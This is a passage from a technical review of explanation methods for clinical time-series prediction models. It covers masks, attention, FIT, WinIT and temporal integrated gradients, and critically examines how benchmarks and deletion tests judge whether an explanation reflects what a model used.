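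CGS-Mask is a deletion mask because it looks for the strips that change the prediction most when their contents are replaced. The replacement can be zero, the patient's average or an average of the surrounding hours. Lu and colleagues leave the hidden hour out of the surrounding average, which fixes the leak in Dynamask's average when the hidden hour is isolated. Inside a strip, the neighbouring hours are also supposed to be hidden, but the formula still uses their original values.

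The method uses a genetic algorithm because strips have no gradients. It starts with a population of random masks arranged on a grid and scores each mask by how much it changes the prediction. It then alters the masks by exchanging strips between a mask and its better neighbours on the grid, replacing a strip with a random new one, or shifting a strip a few hours earlier or later. After a set number of generations, the best mask is the explanation. The search needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works without access to the network's internals. Because the score depends only on the change in prediction and has no penalty for mask size, the number and length of the strips limit how much a mask can hide.

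For one MIMIC-III patient, the strips over the 48 hours before death marked falling blood pressure, a fast heart rate and rapid breathing. Lu and colleagues also surveyed 254 people aged 5 to 83 with varying knowledge of the field, and more than 65% ranked CGS-Mask as the easiest of six methods to understand. In a reading test, people took 6 seconds with a strip mask and answered correctly 85% of the time, compared with 19 seconds and 41% for masks with numerical scores. These results measure how easily people read a mask, not whether it marks the right hours.

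*CoLaX* (2026) also works with segments but scores them with Shapley values instead of searching for one best mask. It replaces a hidden segment with a straight line between its two ends, which avoids sudden jumps at the edges. The result is realistic for a slowly changing variable such as temperature, but in an ECG, drawing a straight line across a heartbeat removes the beat.

### Training a separate explainer

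Queen and colleagues handle unrealistic records differently in TimeX. They train a copy of the original network on masked records, so that such records are no longer unlike its training data, and give no masked records to the original. A second network, the generator, learns to produce the masks. Once trained, it can produce a mask for a new patient directly, whereas Dynamask fits a new mask for every patient.

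For each cell, the generator gives a probability $\pi_{t,d}$ that the cell stays visible, and this probability is the cell's importance score. A penalty keeps the probabilities close to a rate $r$ that the user chooses:

$$\sum_{t,d} \pi_{t,d} \ln\frac{\pi_{t,d}}{r} + (1 - \pi_{t,d}) \ln\frac{1 - \pi_{t,d}}{1 - r}.$$

With a rate of 0.1, the penalty is 2.30 for keeping a cell for certain and 0.11 for hiding it for certain, so the generator keeps a cell only if it helps enough. Another penalty discourages jumps between neighbouring hours.

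TimeX converts the probabilities into zeros and ones before applying them as a mask. Queen and colleagues explain why fractional weights can mislead. Suppose a model responds to whichever value is largest, and a series contains a 10 and a 4. A mask with weights of 0.5 and 0.9 turns them into 5 and 3.6. The first value is still the largest, so the prediction does not change, yet the mask ranks the second value as more important.

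The copy has to behave like the original. One loss trains it to represent two patients' masked records similarly if the original network represents those patients similarly. Another loss does the same for the predicted probabilities. Each hidden cell is replaced with an independent random draw from a normal distribution with that cell's mean and variance, so a hidden stretch of pulse with a standard deviation of 20 jumps by about 23 beats per minute, on average, from one hour to the next. Such jumps are unlike the data the original network was trained on, but the copy was trained on records that contain them.

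In *TimeX++*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) object that TimeX needs the original network's structure and weights, which a hospital using a commercial product may not have. They also warn that two networks can behave alike without using the same evidence, so an explanation of TimeX's copy may not explain the original.

They also object to what they call signalling. The generator receives the whole record before it chooses what to keep, so the altered record can encode the answer. For example, the generator could keep the first hour of temperature for patients at high risk and the second hour for everyone else. The copy could learn this code and predict correctly, even though temperature did not affect the original prediction.

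TimeX++ returns to the original network. Its starting point is the information bottleneck, a principle that looks for a part $X'$ of the record that says as much as possible about the label $Y$ and as little as possible about the rest of the record $X$:

$$\max\; I(Y; X') - \alpha\, I(X; X').$$

$I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is hard to estimate for long records, and maximising it directly risks signalling. Liu and colleagues therefore replace the first term with a check that the original network gives the altered record the same label, and the second with TimeX's penalties on the size and connectedness of the mask.

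The altered record still has to look real. TimeX++ first fills the hidden cells with random values, as TimeX does, and then another network, the conditioner, rewrites the result into a new record. The conditioner is trained to produce records that follow the distribution of real ones, stay close to the randomly filled version and keep the original label.

Requiring the conditioner to keep the label brings back the problem with learned replacements. Because the conditioner is trained to preserve the prediction, it can add its own evidence to the record. If the mask left out a lactate measurement that the model relied on, the conditioner might supply other signs of shock, and the prediction would hold even though the mask was incomplete. Staying close to the randomly filled version limits this but doesn't rule it out.

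*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) extends TimeX++ to also produce counterfactual explanations, which show how a record would have to differ to get another prediction. This partly avoids having to choose a neutral filler. When a counterfactual replaces a pressure of 84 with 115 and the prediction changes, the replacement is part of the explanation, so the doctor can judge whether such a patient could exist.

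## Why is it hard to say which hour mattered?

A sensible replacement value helps a mask show whether a measurement mattered. Showing when it mattered is harder because a recurrent network carries old inputs forward in its hidden state, and many hospital models make a new prediction every hour. A blood pressure from hour 3 may affect the predicted risk at hour 4, hour 40, both, or neither.

### Forgotten by the model or missed by the method

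Take a model whose whole memory is one number. Each hour it keeps nine tenths of the old number and adds the new input:

$$h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + x_t.$$

If a model keeps 90% of its memory each hour, the input from hour 1 has a weight of $0.9^{47}$, or about 0.007, in the memory at hour 48. An explanation that gives hour 1 almost no importance is then correct. If the model kept 99% each hour, the weight would be 0.62, and the same explanation would be wrong.

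A method can also miss an input that the model still uses. Suppose a model raises a flag the first time a patient's lactate exceeds 4 and never lowers it. It predicts a risk of 0.60 with the flag and 0.10 without it. A patient has a lactate of 9 in hour 1 and normal values afterwards. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, so it is zero for hour 1, because a lactate of 8.9 also raises the flag. But replacing the 9 with a normal value lowers the risk from 0.60 to 0.10.

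An attribution matrix that is blank for the early hours looks the same in both cases. Researchers can tell the cases apart by testing the model on data in which only the early hours are informative.

### Vanishing saliency

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues ran this kind of test in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019). Their synthetic series had 100 variables and 100 time steps of random noise. In one block of cells, they added 1 for one class and subtracted 1 for the other, and a network had to tell the classes apart. They computed each cell's saliency, the absolute value of its gradient, and measured how well the saliency overlapped with the block, from 0 to 1. The table compares an ordinary LSTM with one that uses input-cell attention, their remedy.

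| Position of the block | LSTM: accuracy | LSTM: overlap | With input-cell attention: accuracy | With input-cell attention: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0 to 30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| Steps 30 to 70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| Steps 70 to 100 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

When the block came early, the LSTM did little better than guessing. It wasn't using the early steps, so a blank saliency map there was correct. When the block was in the middle, the LSTM was almost always right, so it must have carried the information across at least 30 steps of noise. The saliency method failed in this case because its map still missed the block.

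The overlap measure is harsh, though, because it compares the size of each gradient with the size of the input. A map with the right pattern but very small numbers scores near zero unless someone rescales it first. The best result in the table is only 0.124.

The gradient fades because of the chain rule. For an output $S$ at the last step $T$, the gradient for an input at step $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial h_T}\, J_T\, J_{T-1} \cdots J_{t+1}\, \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}.$$

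Here $J_i$ measures how much the hidden state at step $i$ changes with the previous hidden state, and the formula has one such factor for every step between the input and the prediction. In an LSTM, the size of these factors depends mainly on the forget gate, which scales down the old memory at each step. If the forget gate stays at 0.9, only 0.7% of the original memory remains after 47 steps, as in the one-number memory.

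A network can still classify correctly from a faint trace of an early input if nothing else separates the classes. But the gradient measures sensitivity, and a small change in a recent noise value may move the output more than the same change in an old but informative value, in which case the map highlights the noise.

With input-cell attention, the LSTM cell receives weighted mixtures of all the inputs so far at each step, instead of only the current input, and the network learns the weights. The gradient then has a direct path from the last step to every earlier input. When Ismail and colleagues applied this only to the last ten steps, importance lasted longer than in the ordinary LSTM but still faded.

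The remedy requires training a different network, so it can't explain an LSTM that a hospital already uses. The new network also learned the early block, which the ordinary LSTM could not, so it had a better memory as well as more informative gradients.

The best evidence that an LSTM can use inputs its own gradients miss comes from a study of brain scans. Ismail and colleagues trained an LSTM and a network with input-cell attention to identify which task a person was doing, using scans taken during the task and a rest period after it. The rest-period scans contained no usable information about the task, yet they made up more than 70% of the LSTM's most salient inputs (the top 10%). Removing those inputs lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the inputs that the network with input-cell attention ranked highest lowered it by 6%.

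Gradients also favour recent hours in hospital data. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions*, trained a GRU to predict death from 48 hours of MIMIC-III data. Integrated gradients marked mostly recent hours as important, while the hours marked by Dynamask were spread more evenly over the stay. Leung and colleagues suspect that vanishing gradients cause the preference for recent hours. But nobody knows which hours this GRU used, and recent measurements probably predict death better, so the preference may be partly accurate.

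### The right hour with the wrong variable, and the reverse

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues followed their vanishing saliency paper with *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), which tested ten explanation methods on four types of network and 70 synthetic datasets. Most combinations of method and network identified the informative time steps but not the informative variables within them. If one variable scored high at a given step, nearly all the others did too. For a patient whose blood pressure fell at hour 30, such a method might mark the right hour but highlight sodium and temperature as strongly as blood pressure.

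This pattern holds across all four types of network, though it seems to contradict the earlier finding that saliency misses old time steps. For the LSTM, hiding the highest-scored cells lowered accuracy about as much as hiding cells in random order.

Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, works on top of any scoring method:

1. Compute the ordinary scores for the patient.
2. Set all variables at one hour to zero, recompute the scores and add up how much they changed. Repeat this for every hour.
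3. For each hour whose total exceeds a threshold, set one variable at a time to zero and add up the changes in the same way.
4. Multiply the hour's total by the variable's total to get the score for the cell.

For a 48-hour stay with 17 variables and ten hours above the threshold, rescaling takes 219 explanations instead of one. With simple gradients on a convolutional network, it raised the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map, from 0.331 to 0.399 on one dataset and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another, so most of the error remained. Rescaling also depends on the quality of the original method, because it measures how much hiding a cell changes that method's scores rather than the model's prediction.

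*What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) reports the opposite error. Its simulated series switch between two hidden states, and a different variable determines the outcome in each. Methods based on gradients or attention found the right variable but kept marking it as important for as long as the state lasted. Tonekaboni and colleagues count only the moment of the switch as important.

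Whether it is an error for the mask to mark a variable for as long as a state lasts depends on what the user wants to know. The outcome depends on that variable at every step of the state, so the mask reasonably shows what the current risk depends on, but it doesn't show well what made the risk change.

### Attention weights as importance

Some networks produce weights that look like importance scores. An attention layer gives each time step a weight, usually with the weights adding up to 1, and bases the prediction on the weighted sum. In *MGP-AttTCN* (2019), a sepsis model, the weights for each variable and hour are generally larger close to the time of the prediction. *On the Importance of Step-wise Embeddings for Heterogeneous Clinical Time-Series* (2023) plots attention over intensive care stays and shows it shifting towards the lungs as respiratory failure becomes more likely, which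 the paper calls a potential early warning sign. The survey *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (2021) cautions against reading attention directly as an input's contribution to a medical prediction.

In a recurrent network, an attention weight usually applies to a hidden state, and the hidden state at hour 30 also contains information from hours 1 to 29, so a large weight on hour 30 may be due to a fall in blood pressure at hour 12.

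Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) designed *RETAIN* to avoid this. It predicts heart failure from the diagnoses, drugs and procedures recorded at a patient's past visits. Each visit $x_j$ becomes a vector $v_j = W_{emb}\,x_j$ that contains nothing from other visits. Two recurrent networks read the visits from the latest to the earliest, but they only produce weights. One gives each visit a single weight $\alpha_j$, and the other gives it a vector of weights $\beta_j$. The prediction depends on the sum of $\alpha_j\,\beta_j \odot v_j$ over all visits, so the contribution of variable $k$ at visit $j$ is

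$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j\, W\big(\beta_j \odot W_{emb}[:,k]\big)\, x_{j,k},$$

where $W$ holds the weights of the output layer and $W_{emb}[:,k]$ is the column of $W_{emb}$ for variable $k$.

This formula treats the attention weights as fixed, although the network calculates them from the same record. Suppose a diabetes diagnosis at visit 2 adds nothing by itself but raises the weight on a high blood pressure at visit 1 from 0.2 to 0.8. The formula assigns a contribution only to the blood pressure, yet deleting the diagnosis would lower the predicted risk. Because the $\alpha$ weights add up to 1, a new visit can also reduce an old visit's weight even when the old visit is as medically relevant as before.

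Developers still present attention as an explanation. *CVTA* (2026), a model for irregular clinical data, reports that most of its high-attention links in MIMIC-III agree with clinical intuition. It also tests the weights by erasing the three most attended or three least attended variables, rescaling the remaining weights and measuring the change in the model's error. The erasure test is more relevant to faithfulness, because agreement with intuition shows only that the links are plausible.

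### Explaining the latest shift in risk

Tonekaboni and colleagues developed a method called FIT (Feature Importance in Time) that scores a new measurement by how much of the latest change in the prediction it explains:

$$I(x_S, t) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{0:t-1})\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{0:t-1}, x_{S,t})\big).$$

Here $X_{0:t}$ is the record up to hour $t$, and $x_{S,t}$ is the new value of a variable or group of variables $S$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one predicted distribution is from another. For predicted risks $p$ and $q$, it is $p\ln(p/q) + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$, in units called nats. The first term is the total shift since the previous hour, and the second is the shift that remains when the model receives only $x_{S,t}$ from the new hour.

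If a patient's risk rises from 0.2 to 0.6 within an hour, the total shift is 0.382 nats. Suppose the model would predict 0.5 if the new lactate were the only new value it knew. The remaining shift is then 0.020, and the lactate scores 0.362. Other predictions from the lactate alone give these scores:

| Risk with only the new lactate known | Remaining shift | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.382 |
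| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.362 |
| 0.2 | 0.382 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.751 | -0.369 |

A negative score means that the lactate alone would have moved the prediction further from the final one.

To get the prediction with only the lactate known, FIT must fill in the other variables. It trains a second recurrent network to predict the next hour's values from the past, including how the variables vary together. It then draws several sets of values that fit both the past and the new lactate, runs the model on each and averages the predictions. The drawn values are more realistic than zeros, but a variable can get credit for the effects of others correlated with it. If a high lactate usually comes with a low blood pressure, the drawn pressures will be low, and the lactate will get credit for part of their effect.

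The formula has three consequences that matter to a clinician:

- FIT can't explain a risk that stays high. If the risk has been 0.80 for ten hours, the first term is zero, so no measurement can have a positive score.
- The score has no direction. A measurement that explains a fall in risk scores positive, just like one that explains a rise.
- The scores don't add up to the total shift. Suppose the risk rises from 0.10 to 0.60, and the model would predict 0.20 from the heart rate alone and 0.25 from the lactate alone. The scores are 0.369 and 0.477, which add up to 0.846, but the total shift is 0.751. The heart rate accounts for only a fifth of the rise in probability but gets a score equal to half of the total shift.

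FIT uses only data up to the hour it explains, so it can run during a patient's stay. But Tonekaboni and colleagues say it is currently unsafe to use without further testing on data from the setting where a hospital would deploy it.

### Effects that arrive late

FIT scores a measurement only by the change in prediction at the same hour. If the model responds to a high lactate two hours later, the lactate scores zero because the risk hasn't moved yet. When the risk does move, FIT scores only that hour's measurements for the change. Leung and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which a spike in one variable changes the outcome. When they delayed the change by two steps, FIT's average precision fell from 0.803 to 0.002.

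Their own method, WinIT, scores how much a measurement at hour $a$ matters to the prediction at a later hour $b$ by subtracting one effect from another:

$$I(S,a,b) = i(S)_a^b - i(S)_{a+1}^b.$$

The term $i(S)_a^b$ is the change in the prediction at hour $b$ when the method hides variable $S$ from hour $a$ to hour $b$. A second network replaces the hidden values with ones it predicts from the hours before $a$. When $a = b$, the score is $i(S)_a^a$.

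The subtraction deals with forward filling. Suppose the laboratory measures a lactate of 9 at hour 3, and forward filling copies it into hours 4 and 5. The risk at hour 5 is 0.60 and would be 0.20 with a normal lactate. Hiding only hour 3 would leave two copies in place. WinIT instead compares these cases:

| Hours in which lactate is hidden | Risk at hour 5 | Change in risk | Score of the first hidden hour |
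|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 3 to 5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 only | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

When the method hides hours 4 and 5, the second network still has the 9 from hour 3 and predicts that the lactate stays high, so the risk doesn't change. All the credit goes to hour 3, when the laboratory took the measurement. For a given prediction, a variable's scores also add up to the effect of hiding it for the whole window. (Leung and colleagues add up the changes in the probabilities of all outcomes, which doubles the numbers above.)

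To get one score per cell, WinIT averages $I(S,a,b)$ over the predictions from hour $a$ to the end of a window. The window must be long enough to include the delay, but nobody knows the delay in advance for a real patient. Leung and colleagues used a window of ten steps and found that a wide range of lengths gave similar results in MIMIC-III. Computing time grows in proportion to the window length.

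### Why did the risk go up since this morning?

Clinicians often want to know what has changed since they last saw a patient, sometimes many hours earlier. The hospital system described in *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (2023) sends a red alert if a patient's risk of death is high or has risen enough since the previous day. But its SHAP plots explain each day's prediction separately. If a new infection sharply raises the risk for a patient with long-standing kidney failure, the kidney values could still rank highest in both days' plots.

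*Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues, 2019) presents methods for explaining the increase itself. The simplest, time restriction, gives a score of zero to every measurement taken before the clinician's last visit. This keeps the list of measurements short but excludes older ones whose effect on the prediction is delayed.

Temporal integrated gradients compares the patient's record with a version in which nothing has changed since the clinician's last visit. For example, suppose a patient's temperature is 99°F at noon, 100.1 at 1 pm, 100.2 at 2 pm and 100.9 at 3 pm, and the clinician last visited at 1:30 pm. The comparison record contains 99, 100.1, 100.1 and 100.1. Like ordinary integrated gradients, the method averages the gradients along a path between the two records, then multiplies each measurement's average gradient by the difference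 between its two values. A measurement that hasn't changed therefore scores zero. The path can also help with thresholds, because a trained network's output usually changes steeply but smoothly at a threshold, and a path from a normal lactate to 9 passes through that change. With a flag that switches abruptly, as in the earlier example, the measurement would still score zero, because the gradient is zero on both sides of the threshold.

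The comparison record keeps the original times of all tests. Hardt and colleagues note that more frequent testing raises the predicted risk by itself. This increase occurs in both records, so the method doesn't attribute it to any measurement.

Another method from Hardt and colleagues feeds the network one laboratory result at a time and credits each result with the change in risk right after it. These scores add up exactly to the total increase in risk, but the predictions are noisy. They therefore penalized changes in risk during training, so the method explains a smoother model than the original.

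One intensive care doctor and two medical students jointly judged the explanations for 40 alerts from MIMIC-III. An alert meant a patient's risk had risen by at least half, to 0.2 or more, since hour 12. The raters decided whether each selected result showed that the patient had deteriorated since then.

| Method | Share of top three results judged relevant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random recent results | 0.24 | 0.16 to 0.33 |
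| Gradients, recent results only | 0.31 | 0.23 to 0.39 |
| Attention, recent results only | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| Change in risk after each result | 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| Odds ratio, recent results only | 0.52 | 0.42 to 0.62 |
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.57 | 0.47 to 0.68 |

Attention did not clearly beat random choice. The odds ratio, which is calculated from how often patients with a given result die and involves no neural network, did nearly as well as the best method. The alerts and the explanations also came from different models. The study therefore measures plausibility, meaning whether the selected results are good clinical evidence of deterioration, and provides little information about faithfulness.

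The case of one patient with suspected sepsis, whose risk rose from 62.3% to 86.2%, shows why comparing with earlier values helps. Temporal integrated gradients picked low urine output, a diastolic pressure that had fallen from 72 to 55, and a mean pressure that had fallen from 95 to 74. Neither pressure was alarming by itself, but both had fallen sharply. One version of the odds ratio picked an oxygen saturation of 100%, which was unchanged.

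Work on explaining changes in predictions has continued outside medicine. *AdaptiveDeltaXAI* (Rajkumar, Amure et al., 2026) builds on the Delta-XAI framework. That framework's SWING method gives each input a signed share of the difference between two successive predictions, and the shares add up approximately to that difference. Many models take a sliding window of readings as input, so a reading at position 20 in one window is at position 19 in the next. SWING matches the readings by clock time before it subtracts one explanation from the other.

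Rajkumar and colleagues used SWING to monitor sensors in data centres. In a test on 50 predictions, they changed the inputs that each method ranked highest and did not find that SWING was better than the alternatives. Their system computes a new explanation only when the risk score or the inputs have changed enough, or when the old explanation has reached a maximum age. Otherwise it displays the old one, labelled as context from an earlier event. A hospital screen that reused explanations would need a similar label, or a nurse might mistake an old cause for a new one.

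### A separate map for every prediction

*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, by Shashank Yadav and Vignesh Subbian (2025), examines explanations for a transformer trained on HiRID, an intensive care dataset with a time step every five minutes. At each step, the model uses only current and past data to predict whether circulatory failure will begin within 12 hours. A patient's seven-day record has 2,016 steps and 231 variables.

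Most explanation methods produce one map per prediction. One map for this model has 465,696 cells, and a full set for one patient has about 470 million scores, even excluding cells that come after each prediction. There is no standard way to combine these maps into one, and averaging them would blur the moment when a variable started to matter.

Yadav and Subbian applied 14 methods to two patients. For the methods that produce a separate map for each time step, they compared the maps from two adjacent steps in each patient. The maps differed considerably, although Yadav and Subbian expected a patient's condition to change little within five minutes. Gradient methods assigned most of the importance to the current step and almost none to earlier steps.

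Some of this difference is expected. If a method gives most of the importance to the current step, the highlighted column moves forward one step with each prediction, even when the model works the same way each time. A fairer comparison would align the maps by time before the prediction and check how much the predicted risk had changed. The paper also describes both patients as already in circulatory failure at the chosen steps, but the task excludes such patients, so the model may not have been trained to make the predictions being explained.

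Occlusion and permutation maps also gave importance to measurements taken after the prediction. In a model that uses only past data, changing a later measurement can't alter an earlier prediction, so its score should be zero. Nonzero scores must come from how the software computes or combines the results.

RETAIN's scores became large only after circulatory failure had begun, and then for nearly all variables at once. Yadav and Subbian point out that its designers built it for separate visits, not continuous monitoring. RETAIN's weights are also part of its own network, so they can't explain a different one. FIT's scores changed abruptly, which the paper treats as a weakness, but FIT scores shifts in risk, so its scores should be high when the risk shifts and low in between.

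Yadav and Subbian prefer Dynamask and ExtremalMask, whose scores rose smoothly towards the onset of failure, based on visual evidence from these two patients. They chose the patients because both had complete records and more than one period of circulatory failure. They did not measure whether the marked cells drove the predictions. Jang and colleagues measured this for a model that predicts death in MIMIC-III. They removed the 50 highest-scored cells one at a time and added up the changes in the prediction. The total was 0.342 for integrated gradients and 0.204 for ExtremalMask. This is evidence against a general preference for masks. It doesn't settle which method is better for continuous predictions, because their model makes only one prediction per stay.

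*DynSurvX* (2026), which explains survival predictions that use a patient's data up to a given time, limits the number of scores in another way. It first gives each variable's whole history one Shapley value. It then divides that history into intervals and gives each interval its own value, which shows roughly when the variable mattered without scoring every cell.

### Hindsight

Dynamask and ExtremalMask avoid having to combine maps by fitting one mask to all of a patient's predictions. Yadav and Subbian consider this safe because their model uses only past data, which means a later measurement can't affect an earlier prediction. But a later prediction can still affect the mask's weight on an earlier measurement.

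Suppose two patients have identical records up to hour 20, including a low blood pressure at hour 18, and the model predicts a high risk only when a high lactate follows a low pressure. At hour 22, the first patient's lactate rises and the second patient's stays normal. A preservation mask fitted to the whole stay has to keep the first patient's low pressure to reproduce the later high risk, but it can hide the second patient's. The first patient's mask therefore seems to show a warning at hour 18, even though no explanation computed at that hour could have told the two patients apart, because their records and predicted risks were the same.

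The penalty on jumps in Dynamask's mask makes it harder to tell which hour mattered. Once the mask marks the onset of failure, extending the mark to the hours just before it adds nothing to the penalty, while marking a separate earlier hour adds 2. Scores that rise before the onset may therefore come partly from the penalty. To test this, researchers could cut each record off an hour before the onset, fit the mask again and check whether the same cells still score high.

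Hindsight is acceptable for reviewing a finished stay, for example to find out which measurements a model relied on before a patient died. Yadav and Subbian describe their work as a tool for developing and debugging models, not for making decisions at the bedside.

Using masks at the bedside would require fitting a new one for each prediction, as with Learned Binary Masks. At Dynamask's usual 1,000 search steps, a mask for every five-minute step in a week would take about two million runs of the model per patient. Fitting a mask only when an alert fires would take far fewer runs and would explain the prediction the clinician has to act on.

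WinIT's averaged scores have a milder form of the same problem. With a ten-hour window, the score for a measurement at hour 30 depends on predictions up to hour 39. For the newest measurement, the average contains only one prediction, so a lactate result that takes three hours to affect the predicted risk gets a low score when it arrives. A display could instead show WinIT's scores for only the current prediction, since those scores use only past data. The new lactate would still score low at first, but its score would rise once the model responded to it.

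## How can anyone tell whether a mask reflects what the model used?

Researchers cannot directly observe which input cells a trained network relied on, so they test explanation methods indirectly. They simulate data in which they choose which cells matter, hide the cells that a method ranks highest and record how the prediction changes, or scramble the network's weights and check that the explanation changes too. Each test catches some faults and misses others, and which method performs best often depends on the details of the test.

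### Simulated data with a known answer

The cleanest test uses a formula as the model instead of a trained network, so the important cells are known exactly. Crabbé and van der Schaar did this with an input of 50 variables and 50 time steps. In one version, the output is the sum of the squares of five variables at each of the middle 26 steps and zero at all other steps.

Each method's scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and every cell above a threshold was marked as important. Precision is the share of marked cells that are truly important, and recall is the share of truly important cells that were marked. Both were averaged over all thresholds. Dynamask, which learns a mask for each record, had a precision of 0.99, while occlusion, integrated gradients and sampled Shapley values had precisions of 0.99 to 1.00. Dynamask's recall was 0.58, compared with 0.14 for each of the other three.

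The gap in recall is weak evidence of which method found the right cells. Recall averaged over all thresholds equals the average score of the important cells. This model squares its inputs, so large values contribute more, and with a baseline of zero all three older methods score each important cell by its squared value. Among 130 squared draws from a normal distribution, the largest is about eight times the average. Correct scores would therefore average about 0.13 once the largest is rescaled to 1, which is close to the reported 0.14. Dynamask's recall is higher because its penalty pushes weights towards 1, even for cells that contribute little.

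Most simulations use a trained network, which may not have learned the rule that generated the labels. Tonekaboni and colleagues built a "spike" dataset with three variables, in which the label changes from 0 to 1 at the first spike in one particular variable. Their recurrent network learned this almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. Most methods gave high scores to the right spike. Two simple occlusion methods had a larger area under the precision-recall curve (0.932 and 0.894) than FIT (0.866), which scores a measurement by how much of the latest shift in the prediction it explains. Gradient methods also marked later spikes in the same variable, although these no longer changed the label.

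A simulation can mislead when the network is less accurate, because the researcher knows what generated the labels but the network may have learned something else. Jang and colleagues make this objection to synthetic benchmarks in general. A method that correctly identifies the inputs the network used would score lower if those inputs did not generate the labels.

### Two answer keys for one benchmark

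In the "state" benchmark, a lot depends on how a correct answer is defined. Each series has 200 steps, three variables, here called A, B and C, and a hidden state that switches between two values. The odds of a positive label depend only on B in one state and only on C in the other. Researchers train a recurrent network to predict the label at every step.

Tonekaboni and colleagues, who designed the benchmark, count a cell as important only at the moment the state changes. Crabbé and van der Schaar reran it but counted the variable that determines the label as important at every step, which makes a third of all cells important. Both teams report the AUROC, the probability that an important cell gets a higher score than an unimportant one, so random scores would give 0.5.

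| Method | AUROC if only state changes count | AUROC if every step counts |
|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.798 | 0.85 or less |
| Integrated gradients | 0.565 | 0.91 |
| Dynamask | not tested | 0.93 |

Integrated gradients goes from near chance to almost level with the winner. The networks and settings also differed between the two papers, but the change of answer key is enough to explain a swing of this size. Take a series with 14 state changes, which is roughly the number that the near-chance results in the FIT paper suggest. One answer key has 14 important cells out of 600, and the other has 200. A flawless explanation under one key scores as follows under the other:

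| Explanation | AUROC if only state changes count | AUROC if every step counts |
|---|---|---|
| Marks exactly the 14 changes | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Marks the relevant variable at all 200 steps | 0.84 | 1.00 |

A perfect explanation of the changes would score close to chance under the second key. A perfect explanation of every step would score 0.84 under the first key, higher than FIT's 0.798, though only 7% of the cells it marks would count as correct. The right key depends on what the user wants to know, so the benchmark can't determine it.

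The setup also helped Dynamask, because Crabbé and van der Schaar searched only for masks that cover between 15% and 35% of the cells, and the true share is 33%. The resulting masks marked 32%. For a real patient, nobody knows the true share in advance. They also report that integrated gradients marked 87% of cells as important, counting every cell with a rescaled score above 0.5. If the scores were signed, rescaling would put a cell with no effect somewhere in the middle of the scale, so this threshold may have counted many cells that integrated gradients had scored near zero.

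Even the every-step key doesn't quite describe what the network uses. The network isn't given the hidden state, so it has to infer it from the variables. B averages 1.6 in one state and -0.4 in the other, while C averages 0.5 and -1.5 respectively. So even when B determines the label, C helps the network infer the state, and changing C would change the prediction. A faithful explanation should therefore give C some credit, but both answer keys would penalise it for doing so.

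Results on the benchmark also vary between teams. When Jang and colleagues reran it in 2025, Dynamask's precision was 0.335, compared with 0.88 in the original paper. Marking cells at random would give 0.335 if they counted every step, as the high scores of other methods suggest they did. Occlusion's precision rose from 0.63 to 0.88, and that of LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single prediction, rose from 0.49 to 0.94. Differences in the trained network, the scaling of the scores or the mask settings could each have contributed, but the published numbers aren't enough to tell which did.

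Testing on models with known formulas can also reveal methods that are right by accident. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* tested three models, two of which ignore a given variable while the third uses it. WinIT, which measures delayed effects, gave that variable a score of zero in all three. It was right for two models only because it never detected the variable's effect. The paper still judges FIT, WinIT and Dynamask to be the existing methods whose structure comes closest to what time series need.

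### Removing the top-ranked cells

Real patient data has no ground truth for which cells a model used, so the usual substitute is to hide the cells that a method ranks highest and measure how much the model's predictions worsen. Tonekaboni and colleagues did this with two recurrent models trained on 22,988 admissions from MIMIC-III. A GRU with an AUC of 0.794 predicted death within the next 48 hours, and an LSTM predicted interventions such as ventilation and vasopressors. They hid each patient's 50 highest-scored cells and recorded how far the AUC fell. GradSHAP in the table is a gradient-based estimate of Shapley values.

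| Method | Fall in AUC, death | Fall in AUC, interventions |
|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.133 ± 0.025 | 0.050 ± 0.012 |
| Occlusion with random values | 0.095 ± 0.042 | 0.058 ± 0.009 |
| LIME | 0.087 ± 0.000 | 0.064 ± 0.018 |
| GradSHAP | 0.065 ± 0.062 | 0.072 ± 0.017 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.056 ± 0.014 | 0.068 ± 0.015 |

FIT worsened predictions of death more than any other method but ranked sixth of seven on interventions. Both results are less clear than the averages suggest. FIT beat plain occlusion on deaths by 0.038, which is less than the spread in occlusion's result, and trailed GradSHAP on interventions by 0.022, which is only slightly more than the spread in GradSHAP's.

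Two design choices favor FIT. The test on deaths included only patients whose predicted risk changed by more than 0.85 during the stay, and FIT is built to explain changes in risk. The test also replaced each hidden value with the previous one, which changes nothing when a value has been abnormal for hours, so marking a persistently high lactate does not improve a method's score. A second test on deaths did not select patients this way. Hiding the cells above the 95th percentile of each method's scores lowered the AUC by 0.046 for FIT and 0.045 for the gradient method DeepLIFT.

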